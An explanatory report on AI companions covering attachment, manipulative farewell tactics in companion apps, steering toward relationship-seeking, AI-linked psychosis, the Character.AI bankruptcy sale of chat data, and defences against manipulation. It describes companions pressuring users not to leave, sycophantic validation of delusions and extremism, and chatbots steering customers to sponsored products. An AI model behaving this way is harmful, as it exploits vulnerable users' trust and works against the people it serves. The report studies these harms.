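AI companions may do the least for people with few social ties, who seem to need them most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people in this group who sought emotional support from AI companions. Their low well-being may be the reason they sought support, so this finding doesn't prove that the companions harmed them. Together with the results on heavy use, it suggests that chatbots help most as an occasional supplement for people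 who also have someone else to talk to.

### Is it attachment, addiction or neither?

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that the 12 studies it examined had shown neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction. In psychology, attachment is the kind of bond that leads a frightened child to look for one particular parent, calm down when that parent comes, and protest when the parent leaves. Addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing despite serious harm, often with withdrawal symptoms. A high score on a questionnaire about needing a chatbot doesn't establish either.

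Nguyen and colleagues, however, cite research that documented withdrawal, relapse and growing use, along with lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork. People have also reported grief when a companion service shut down, which looks like attachment. But much of this evidence comes from online forums and users' own accounts, and people with unusually strong feelings are probably the most likely to post. Even where the compulsion is real, it may not be specific to the chatbot, since someone who can't put down an AI companion might find it just as hard to put down a phone.

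Whether dependence is called attachment or addiction matters for treatment, because a clinic would handle an addiction differently from loneliness. The label matters less when judging whether a provider could exploit someone, because a user can find it hard to refuse an AI companion's suggestions without meeting the definition of either attachment or addiction.

Experiments could settle much of the dispute. To test for addiction, researchers could randomly assign regular users either to continue using their companion or to give it up for a month in return for payment. Withdrawal symptoms and failed attempts to stay away would support calling it an addiction. If people switched to social media and felt fine, it would be hard to call the problem an addiction to chatbots. To test for attachment, researchers could offer upset users either their own companion or an identical one without the shared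 memories. If both comforted them equally well, users would be relying on a service rather than on a particular companion.

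## How can emotional attachment be used against the user?

People who are emotionally attached to an AI companion are easier to keep in a conversation, and may also be easier to sell to, get information from, persuade or direct. The evidence is strongest for keeping people talking, which researchers have observed in commercial apps and reproduced in experiments. Most of the evidence for the other uses comes from people who had no bond with the chatbot, or from hypothetical scenarios. It is still unclear whether attachment itself makes people easier to persuade.

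### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three sets of chat records. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion and announced that it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and judged whether each used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative: 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as "nearly half", but its own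 counts don't support that. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

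| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages after the goodbye | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
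| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.)

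All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's figure that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times comes from comparing 3.60 messages with 0.23. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective message kept people for about 82 extra seconds. If the tactic kept working, someone who says goodbye to a companion once a day would spend about eight extra hours a year with it.

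The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because that is his role. The most common tactic in the apps was one of the least effective in the experiment, which suggests that nobody had carefully tuned these replies to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from neither.

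### Why did people stay?

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how enjoyable it would have been to continue. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest and then leaving. One participant asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

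These explanations rest on correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the feelings. A second experiment with 1,160 people supports them more directly. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

Some people also replied to manipulative messages out of politeness. In the 250 conversations with such replies that the researchers read, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening.

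The second experiment also varied how long people had talked to Jessie beforehand, and the tactic worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. It therefore doesn't depend on attachment, so it could affect more people, but the experiments provide little evidence about how attachment changes its effect. Long-term users might find it harder to leave, or they might have learned to ignore the tactic.

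In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. After the promise of one more thing, it was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore among the least risky for the company. A later summary by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive the manipulative intent.

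Users of real AI companions describe gentler methods. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants said their companions ended every message with a question. One companion told a student who was leaving for school that it wanted to hear that night how the day had gone. It is hard to call this manipulation, since a good friend might say the same, but it gives the student a reason to open the app again that evening.

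### The urge to give care

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) proposes that companions trigger people's urge to look after others as well as their attachment. This urge may also make it hard to leave. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which makes a distressed person seek comfort, from the caregiving system, which makes people comfort someone else. In De Freitas's account, a companion that begs a user to stay appeals to both, because the user would lose a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to be suffering.

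The idea is another explanation of why some users might withdraw from other people. They may be giving the companion the care they would otherwise have given friends. De Freitas expects adolescents to be especially vulnerable, as well as older people who have lost family or pets.

The farewell experiments give the hypothesis little support so far. Guilt did not explain the messages' effects, and "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect of the five. But people who have known a chatbot for 15 minutes have little reason to feel responsible for it. De Freitas predicts that simulated distress will work better if researchers first increase people's attachment to the chatbot, for example through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure. To test this, researchers could have half the participants use a companion daily for a month while the others meet it only once. The companion would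 then beg a random half of each group to stay. If begging worked no better on the long-term users, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Selling to attached users

Companion apps can make money from longer conversations. Of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, all but Flourish sold premium features, and three also showed advertisements. In one hook that the paper quotes, the companion mentions a selfie it took that day and asks whether the user wants to see it. An app could use the same message to sell subscriptions by letting only subscribers open the picture.

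The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed that a chatbot can sell to people who have no attachment to it. The effect of attachment on sales is less clear, because a user might buy something to please a companion chatbot, or might feel betrayed by the pitch and leave.

There is better evidence that a companion can increase demand for companionship itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes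 every weekday for four weeks.

People who used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended than those who used the colder ones (by 6 points on a 100-point scale). They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6 points). But while people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one.

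A provider could therefore keep customers even as they enjoy the product less and less, though the trial measured intentions and feelings, not purchases. The moderately relationship-seeking version had the strongest effects, while the most relationship-seeking version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate level.

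### Drawing out secrets

In the same trial, people rated their comfort with telling the AI personal things at an average of 68 out of 100 across all versions. The relationship-seeking versions added only 2.5 points. The topic of conversation made a larger difference. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 4 points higher than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points. These ratings measure how comfortable people felt, not what they revealed.

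A service may not need a detailed profile to make people feel close to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots could draw on earlier sessions or the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and others had neither. Closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice.

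AI can also extract information from people who are trying to withhold it. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen of the AI Security Institute described games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to keep secrets from an AI partner. Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at getting the secrets out. The players had no existing bond with the AI, so the result shows skill at questioning, not the effect of emotional attachment.

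An official who complains to an AI companion every night about work might mention a colleague's drinking or a delayed project without thinking of it as a leak. Kirk and colleagues call the high level of self-disclosure in their trial disconcerting for security and privacy. The company that runs the companion may already store such conversations, and a government with power over the company could then get them without hacking anyone. This is one argument for the proposals to review foreign ownership of these services.

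A foreign-run companion could also spread propaganda, like the hypothetical Russian app in the E-International Relations article. For now, both the spying and the propaganda are scenarios. Neither that article nor the published summaries of a RAND report on deliberate psychological manipulation through AI give a confirmed case of a state exploiting a companion.

### Delusions and radicalisation

*Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the American think tank RAND, examines whether an adversary could use AI to induce psychosis, a state in which people lose contact with reality. According to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, RAND found 49 documented cases of "AI-induced psychosis" after long interactions with chatbots. Kiplinger writes that about half of these people had earlier mental health conditions, while HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions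 for National Security* says most did. Both could be right if the share is slightly above half.

RAND's proposed explanation is that the chatbot's validation and the user's vulnerabilities reinforce each other. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are sending him coded messages. The chatbot calls this perceptive, so he becomes more confident and brings new "evidence". The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which contains more and more messages written as if the suspicion were true. This can happen even if he isn't attached to the chatbot, but someone who prefers it to his friends has fewer people to contradict him.

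There are too few cases, and the reporting is too uneven, to show how common the problem is. It is also unclear whether chatbot use causes psychosis, since someone who is becoming psychotic may start using a chatbot more. According to HSToday, RAND concludes that the near-term danger to national security is likely limited and unlikely to reach people in key roles. RAND is more worried about adversaries who target particular people or groups, and about future systems that could deliberately exploit the loop.

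Clinicians have begun to publish more detailed cases. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a psychosis that began during chatbot use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no earlier psychosis who hoped to recover her brother in digital form. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking, so the chatbot was at most one of several causes. The psychiatrists could see from her chat logs how it had reflected her delusions, which they could not have learned reliably from a patient's memory alone.

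Validation could similarly reinforce extremist beliefs. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by the extremism research organisation ISD, rated one in 30 responses from mainstream AI systems as high risk. Companions were riskier than general-purpose models because they more often offered uncritical or emotional validation. The average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on. These scores rate the replies and don't show that anyone became more extreme after reading them.

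### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

It seems plausible that people would give more weight to an argument from a companion they love. Leibo and colleagues raised a similar concern about loneliness, and Gausen mentions that an AI might use rapport to persuade. But the available experiments test familiarity, friendliness or small talk rather than attachment.

In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who already trusted the assistant before the hidden persuasion began moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and the others by 0.021. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

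A friendly tone can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant argued against it. Greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, and so did explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies. With both together, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The study didn't test the effect of attachment formed over months of companionship.

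Rapport may strengthen a persuader's influence in some situations and not in others. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a discussion of eating habits in which one AI agent tried to persuade another. When the second agent gave in, people's attitudes changed more if an icebreaker conversation had come first. When the second agent resisted, people who had the icebreaker changed their attitudes less than those in a version without a second agent.

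Kirk and colleagues came closest to properly testing whether a relationship-seeking AI persuades better. In their political conversations, the AI argued for a policy, and people rated their support before and after. Comparing these ratings across the five versions of the AI would show whether the relationship-seeking ones were more persuasive, but the main results cover attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI. The trial did find that a month with the relationship-seeking versions made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, while a single session had no such effect. This was a change in belief about AI itself, not about a policy the AI was arguing for.

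The researchers also found that steering the model towards relationships made it more sycophantic. Sycophancy on their tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these settings covered a slightly wider range than those used in the trial. This complicates any test of attachment, because a warmer companion may change someone's mind simply by agreeing with what they already half believe.

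To measure the effect of attachment alone, researchers could have people use a companion chatbot for a month and then hear the same argument either from it or from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same style and knowledge of them. If people changed their views more when their own companion made the argument, the relationship would be the likely reason.

### Directing what people do

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Telling the AI to rely on information again worked well for changing people's views, but it was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. Persuasion experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss whatever makes an AI companion's requests effective.

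Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and how much they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. They combined the answers into one score. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI raised this score by less than 3 points, while talking about personal matters raised it by almost 9. A person who brings a real problem to a chatbot presumably wants advice, so the topic may influence what people do more than the chatbot's warmth does.

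In the most serious real case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, killed himself shortly after his Character.AI companion urged him to "come home" to it. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) cites his death as an example of how vulnerable attachment can make a user, but says the psychological mechanisms in such cases remain unclear. His case alone isn't enough to separate the effects of his attachment, the companion's words and other factors in his life.

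## What happens to attached users when a service is changed, sold or shut down?

Users of an AI companion have little say in its future. The provider can change the companion's personality overnight, raise the price, or shut it down. If the provider goes bankrupt, a buyer can acquire the characters and chat histories and benefit from the trust that users placed in the previous owner.

### When the companion changes

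In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from its chatbots, a feature it had advertised and sold to subscribers. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Users complained that their companions had turned cold, and some called them "lobotomised". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

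Julian De Freitas and three co-authors studied users' reactions to the update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Replika users in the study also said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who answer surveys about a companion are probably more attached than the average user, but the study shows that a software change can feel like a death to some users.

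People can mourn a product even when its technology isn't advanced. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe mourning ceremonies in Japan for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended. They call this weakness "vulnerability to product sunsetting", and include in it updates that change a companion so much that users experience a loss.

The Replika study also suggests how a new owner could exploit attached users without driving them away. People value a companion less when it seems to have become somebody else, so the owner would do best to keep its name, manner and memories, and change only what it recommends. Most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice that kind of change in a chatbot they had just met. Long-term users might notice it sooner, or be more willing to excuse it.

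### GPT-4o and the power of protest

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Some people complained because their work depended on the older model. Knox and colleagues note that others mourned it. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

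OpenAI gave notice on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because free users could not choose it. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February.

Attached users seem to have the most power when a change surprises everyone and the company can easily reverse it. By 2026 OpenAI had warned people and given its newer models more adjustable personalities, so it risked less by refusing to reverse a change. Luka only partly reversed its change, restoring role-play for existing customers.

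These protests can work against the users' own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and the model's warmth was part of what people later missed. When a provider tries to make a companion less sycophantic, the users who depend on it most may resist most strongly. But providers also change products to save money, and protest may then be the only check on them.

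A provider could also direct its users' anger at a regulator, for example by having companions warn that a proposed law would "end" them. This is hypothetical, but TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when it urged American users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls swamped congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill unanimously the same day. Users attached to a companion might keep up the pressure for longer, though politicians could take their distress as a reason to regulate.

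### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters that play anyone from a video-game hero to a therapist. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month and facing lawsuits over harm to minors.

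Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that lets it keep operating while it sells its assets. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court-approved notice of the sale, names Disney as the opening bidder under an agreement dated 13 October. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. Its offer did not include the app, the finished models or the chats. Disney also budgeted $180 million for the company's staff, according to *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026). Whoever bought the app would therefore get the users' chat histories without most of the people who ran the service.

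On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they wanted from any buyer of the platform. They later objected to the bidding rules, partly because Disney would keep the staff even if another bidder won.

The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, also raised concerns on 27 October. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. It also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had told a user, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on the sale of personal data.

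The judge, Brendan Shannon, overruled the objections and approved the bidding rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the app and other remaining assets. The contract offered everything "as is" and contained none of the nine conditions that the states had set in October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

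On 14 November Character.AI named an opening bidder for these assets, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge accepted the bid only on condition that the company name them, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Without knowing this, nobody outside the deal could have checked the buyer's other businesses, its privacy record or any links to a foreign government.

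The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 19 days before the sale hearing. Two days later the states objected again, in a coalition that had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

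Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Including other forms of payment, the bid was worth more than $32 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. As of 6 December, the court had approved neither sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

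The promise about minors leaves some gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably be treated as an adult, and Character.AI gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age in 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The announcement also doesn't explain what happens to chats that a user who is now 19 wrote at 16.

### What could a buyer do with the chats and characters?

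Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the information goes with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a serious argument, because an attached user who wants to keep a companion needs the new owner to have the companion's memories. But those memories would also help the new owner influence that user.

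American bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly if the company promised not to transfer it. In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart, which Disney partly owned, went bankrupt and tried to sell its customer list, which it had promised never to share. Regulators objected, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress changed the law in 2005. If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data when it files for bankruptcy, the company can now sell the data only in line with that policy, or after an ombudsman's review and a court's approval.

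The date of the policy could therefore matter a great deal. Character.AI's policy, as updated in July, permits a transfer if the company is sold. The attorneys general say the company had promised users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The US Trustee wants the company to document earlier versions of the policy and show how it told users about the changes. The state attorneys general could cite a chatbot's assurance of confidentiality as evidence that the company misled people, even though the assurance is not a privacy policy.

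People also disagree about how far the old policy would restrict the buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, says the buyer would have to follow it but could change it if users consent, perhaps in return for incentives. An attached user might consent without an incentive if they had to agree before they could talk to their companion again. Oregon's justice department warns that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the chats again (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). That warning concerned the November terms, and some states' privacy laws give residents a right to deletion that a sale contract can't remove. The court could also add protections to its order.

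The buyer would face fewer limits on what it could do with the characters. Privacy rules cover where a conversation goes and what a company may use it for, but they don't require a character to stay the same. Within the limits of consumer protection law, a new owner could make a character more flirtatious, charge for its affection or have it recommend products. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November deal included the company's advertising accounts as well as its models and app.

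Before the sale, Character.AI was losing an amount equal to the whole cash price about every three months. Costs should fall once most of the staff leave for Disney, but the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, will probably still have to charge users more, show them more advertisements or spend less on the service. None of this shows that Smirks and Pangs plans to exploit anyone. According to the company's announcement, the buyer is committed to maintaining high safety and privacy standards.

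### What the states asked for

The states want any buyer to honour users' opt-outs and the company's earlier privacy commitments. They also want limits on the transfer and resale of sensitive conversations. In their November objection, they asked the court to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and the models trained on that data, from the sale.

The request about models goes furthest. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) explains that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it, and that outsiders can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. So even if the sale left out minors' accounts, the buyer might still get information from their chats. There are precedents for a stricter remedy. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built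 on data its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13.

If Character.AI used the sensitive chats to train its main models, excluding those models would seriously harm attached users by ending or changing most of the characters. Retraining without the chats would be slow and expensive for a company with so little money. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The court could therefore find out which models the request affects before deciding.

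Jones wants the court to postpone the sale until it has those answers. At the earlier rate of loss, a two-month delay would cost $16 million to $18 million, or about two thirds of the winning cash bid. The delay might also lead to a shutdown if the buyer withdrew, although the company has a backup bidder.

### How does the 23andMe sale compare?

The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, and its sale raised many of the same issues. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without customers' consent. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, promised to follow the existing privacy policy, delete data on request and let people opt out of research. The court approved the sale that June, though a few states, including California, still objected.

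| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Genetic data of about 15 million customers | Chats from more than 21 million US accounts, before the exclusion of minors |
| Winning bid | $305 million | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in total |
| Buyer | Nonprofit led by the co-founder | New company backed by an investment firm |
| Privacy ombudsman | Yes | Yes |
| What a customer loses by deleting everything | Reports on ancestry and health | The companion and its memory of the relationship |

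23andMe's records were more sensitive than chats in that genetic data is permanent and also reveals something about relatives. But chats reveal what someone fears and who they love, which is more useful to a persuader.

Deletion is also a much easier choice for 23andMe customers, who can download their reports first and lose little. About 1.9 million people, roughly 15% of customers, had asked 23andMe to delete their data by June 2025. Character.AI users can also request a copy of their data and delete their accounts before the sale, as Bradbury (2026) explains in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*. But users who delete their accounts also lose their companions, so a low number of deletions won't show that users are happy about the buyer.

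Saubestre proposes that users at least have to opt in before their data goes to a new owner. This requirement would protect people who have forgotten their accounts, since their chats would not be transferred. It would protect attached users less, because they might agree to almost anything to keep the companion. They would have a freer choice if they could keep it while refusing to let the buyer use old chats for advertising or training.

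### Should companions be kept alive?

Knox and colleagues suggest several ways to protect users when a product closes, including insurance that pays for the servers and contracts that require a company to release its code. These remedies differ in whether they help people leave a companion or stay with it. The researchers present their analysis as hypotheses to be tested.

Notice gives people time to save conversations, say goodbye and arrange other support. GPT-4o's users had none in 2025 and about two weeks in 2026. Failing companies struggle to pay for a long notice period. At Character.AI's rate of loss, three months would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much cash as the whole app brought in, although a company that was only winding down could spend less. This is the argument for requiring companies to set money aside or buy insurance while they are still financially healthy.

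An exported chat history keeps a record of the relationship but isn't enough to recreate the companion, because the replies also depend on the model. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Common file formats would make this easier and leave users less dependent on one provider, but they would also give a second company the private information in those chats.

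A company can go further by releasing its software so that users can run it themselves. The American company Embodied made Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children that depended on the company's servers. When Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it released software that let technically skilled owners keep their robots running. If a companion runs on the user's own computer, neither a new owner of the service nor a hidden system prompt can change it. But nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful, and publishing a model trained on private chats could expose those chats.

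Some people would object to a duty to keep companions running, because if a companion makes someone more isolated, the duty would prolong that harm along with the relationship. Such a duty could also discourage providers from making a companion less sexual or less flattering. Knox and colleagues list the absence of natural endpoints as a harmful trait, because a companion that never ages or moves away gives its user no occasion to stop. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot if he could no longer talk to it.

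This is a good argument against forcing companies to run companions indefinitely, but it doesn't justify switching them off without warning. The people most dependent on a companion are likely to suffer most from a sudden loss, and some may be using it to cope with suicidal thoughts. Advance notice, data deletion and a copy of the chats all help people leave, so they can be justified even if the companion was bad for its users. Insurance and released code are harder to justify, because they can prolong a harmful relationship as easily as a good one.

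A planned ending might make it easier to leave a companion. Knox and colleagues suggest that the companion could gradually become more independent, ask for longer periods alone or reach the end of its story. Their example is Tamagotchi, the digital pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected pets died, but some pets that were well cared for found a partner and left. A similar ending could spare an adult the feeling of having abandoned someone.

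A companion's farewell could also deceive people about why the service is closing, or become a sales tactic. A companion that tells users it must leave unless they subscribe would put the same pressure on them as the app messages that begged people not to say goodbye. The provider should therefore announce the closure under its own name, with the date and the reason, and keep offers out of the companion's farewell.

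## Which defences reduce manipulation and dependence?

In experiments, two defences have sharply reduced steering: a short request that users add to their question, and a display that names a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Both were tested under more favourable conditions than those of ordinary use. There is less evidence on defences against emotional dependence, and most of it is indirect.

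### What users can do

In May 2026, Maier and colleagues tested whether customers can stop a chatbot from favouring a sponsor by asking it to. They repeated their experiment with the expensive sponsored flights, adding one of four short requests to the simulated customer's message.

| Request added to the message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
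|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table made all twelve models recommend the sponsored flight less often, although one small model, IBM's Granite, still did so 8% of the time. On GPT-4o, the request also worked better than an instruction from the operator to serve only the customer, which reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

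However, the same request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction worked nearly as well on its own, so the table may have added little. The test also covered only a single choice between two options already given to the model. A table doesn't help if the chatbot leaves out the best product, and price can't settle a question such as whether to end a friendship. A provider could also instruct its model to resist such requests, which the experiment didn't test.

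Users also have to know to ask, so Maier and colleagues favour teaching this in schools. They also expect price-comparison sites to limit what sponsors can charge. They acknowledge that neither would much help someone in financial distress whose chatbot recommends a payday lender. In that case, they see safety training of the model as the only remedy.

A short lesson can make people more careful, at least immediately afterwards. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 Americans a three-minute lesson with two rules: think a problem through before consulting an AI, and check important information with an independent source before acting on it. Another 75 people had an equally long lesson on subjects such as passwords and backups. On an 18-question test right after the lesson, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of about 1.4 correct answers.

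The test was closer to a quiz on scams and false news than to a conversation with a manipulative chatbot. One question described an email from a chief executive asking for gift cards. About 80% of the trained group chose to check with the executive through another channel, compared with 65% of the others. The difference between the groups in spotting false statements could be due to chance. Aydin measured what people said they would do, and only once. The rule about checking is also of little use to someone attached to an AI companion, because they can't check a statement like "I would miss you".

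### Warnings and reminders during a conversation

Warnings may work better when they point to particular sentences. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported a trial in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. About half of them used a display called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

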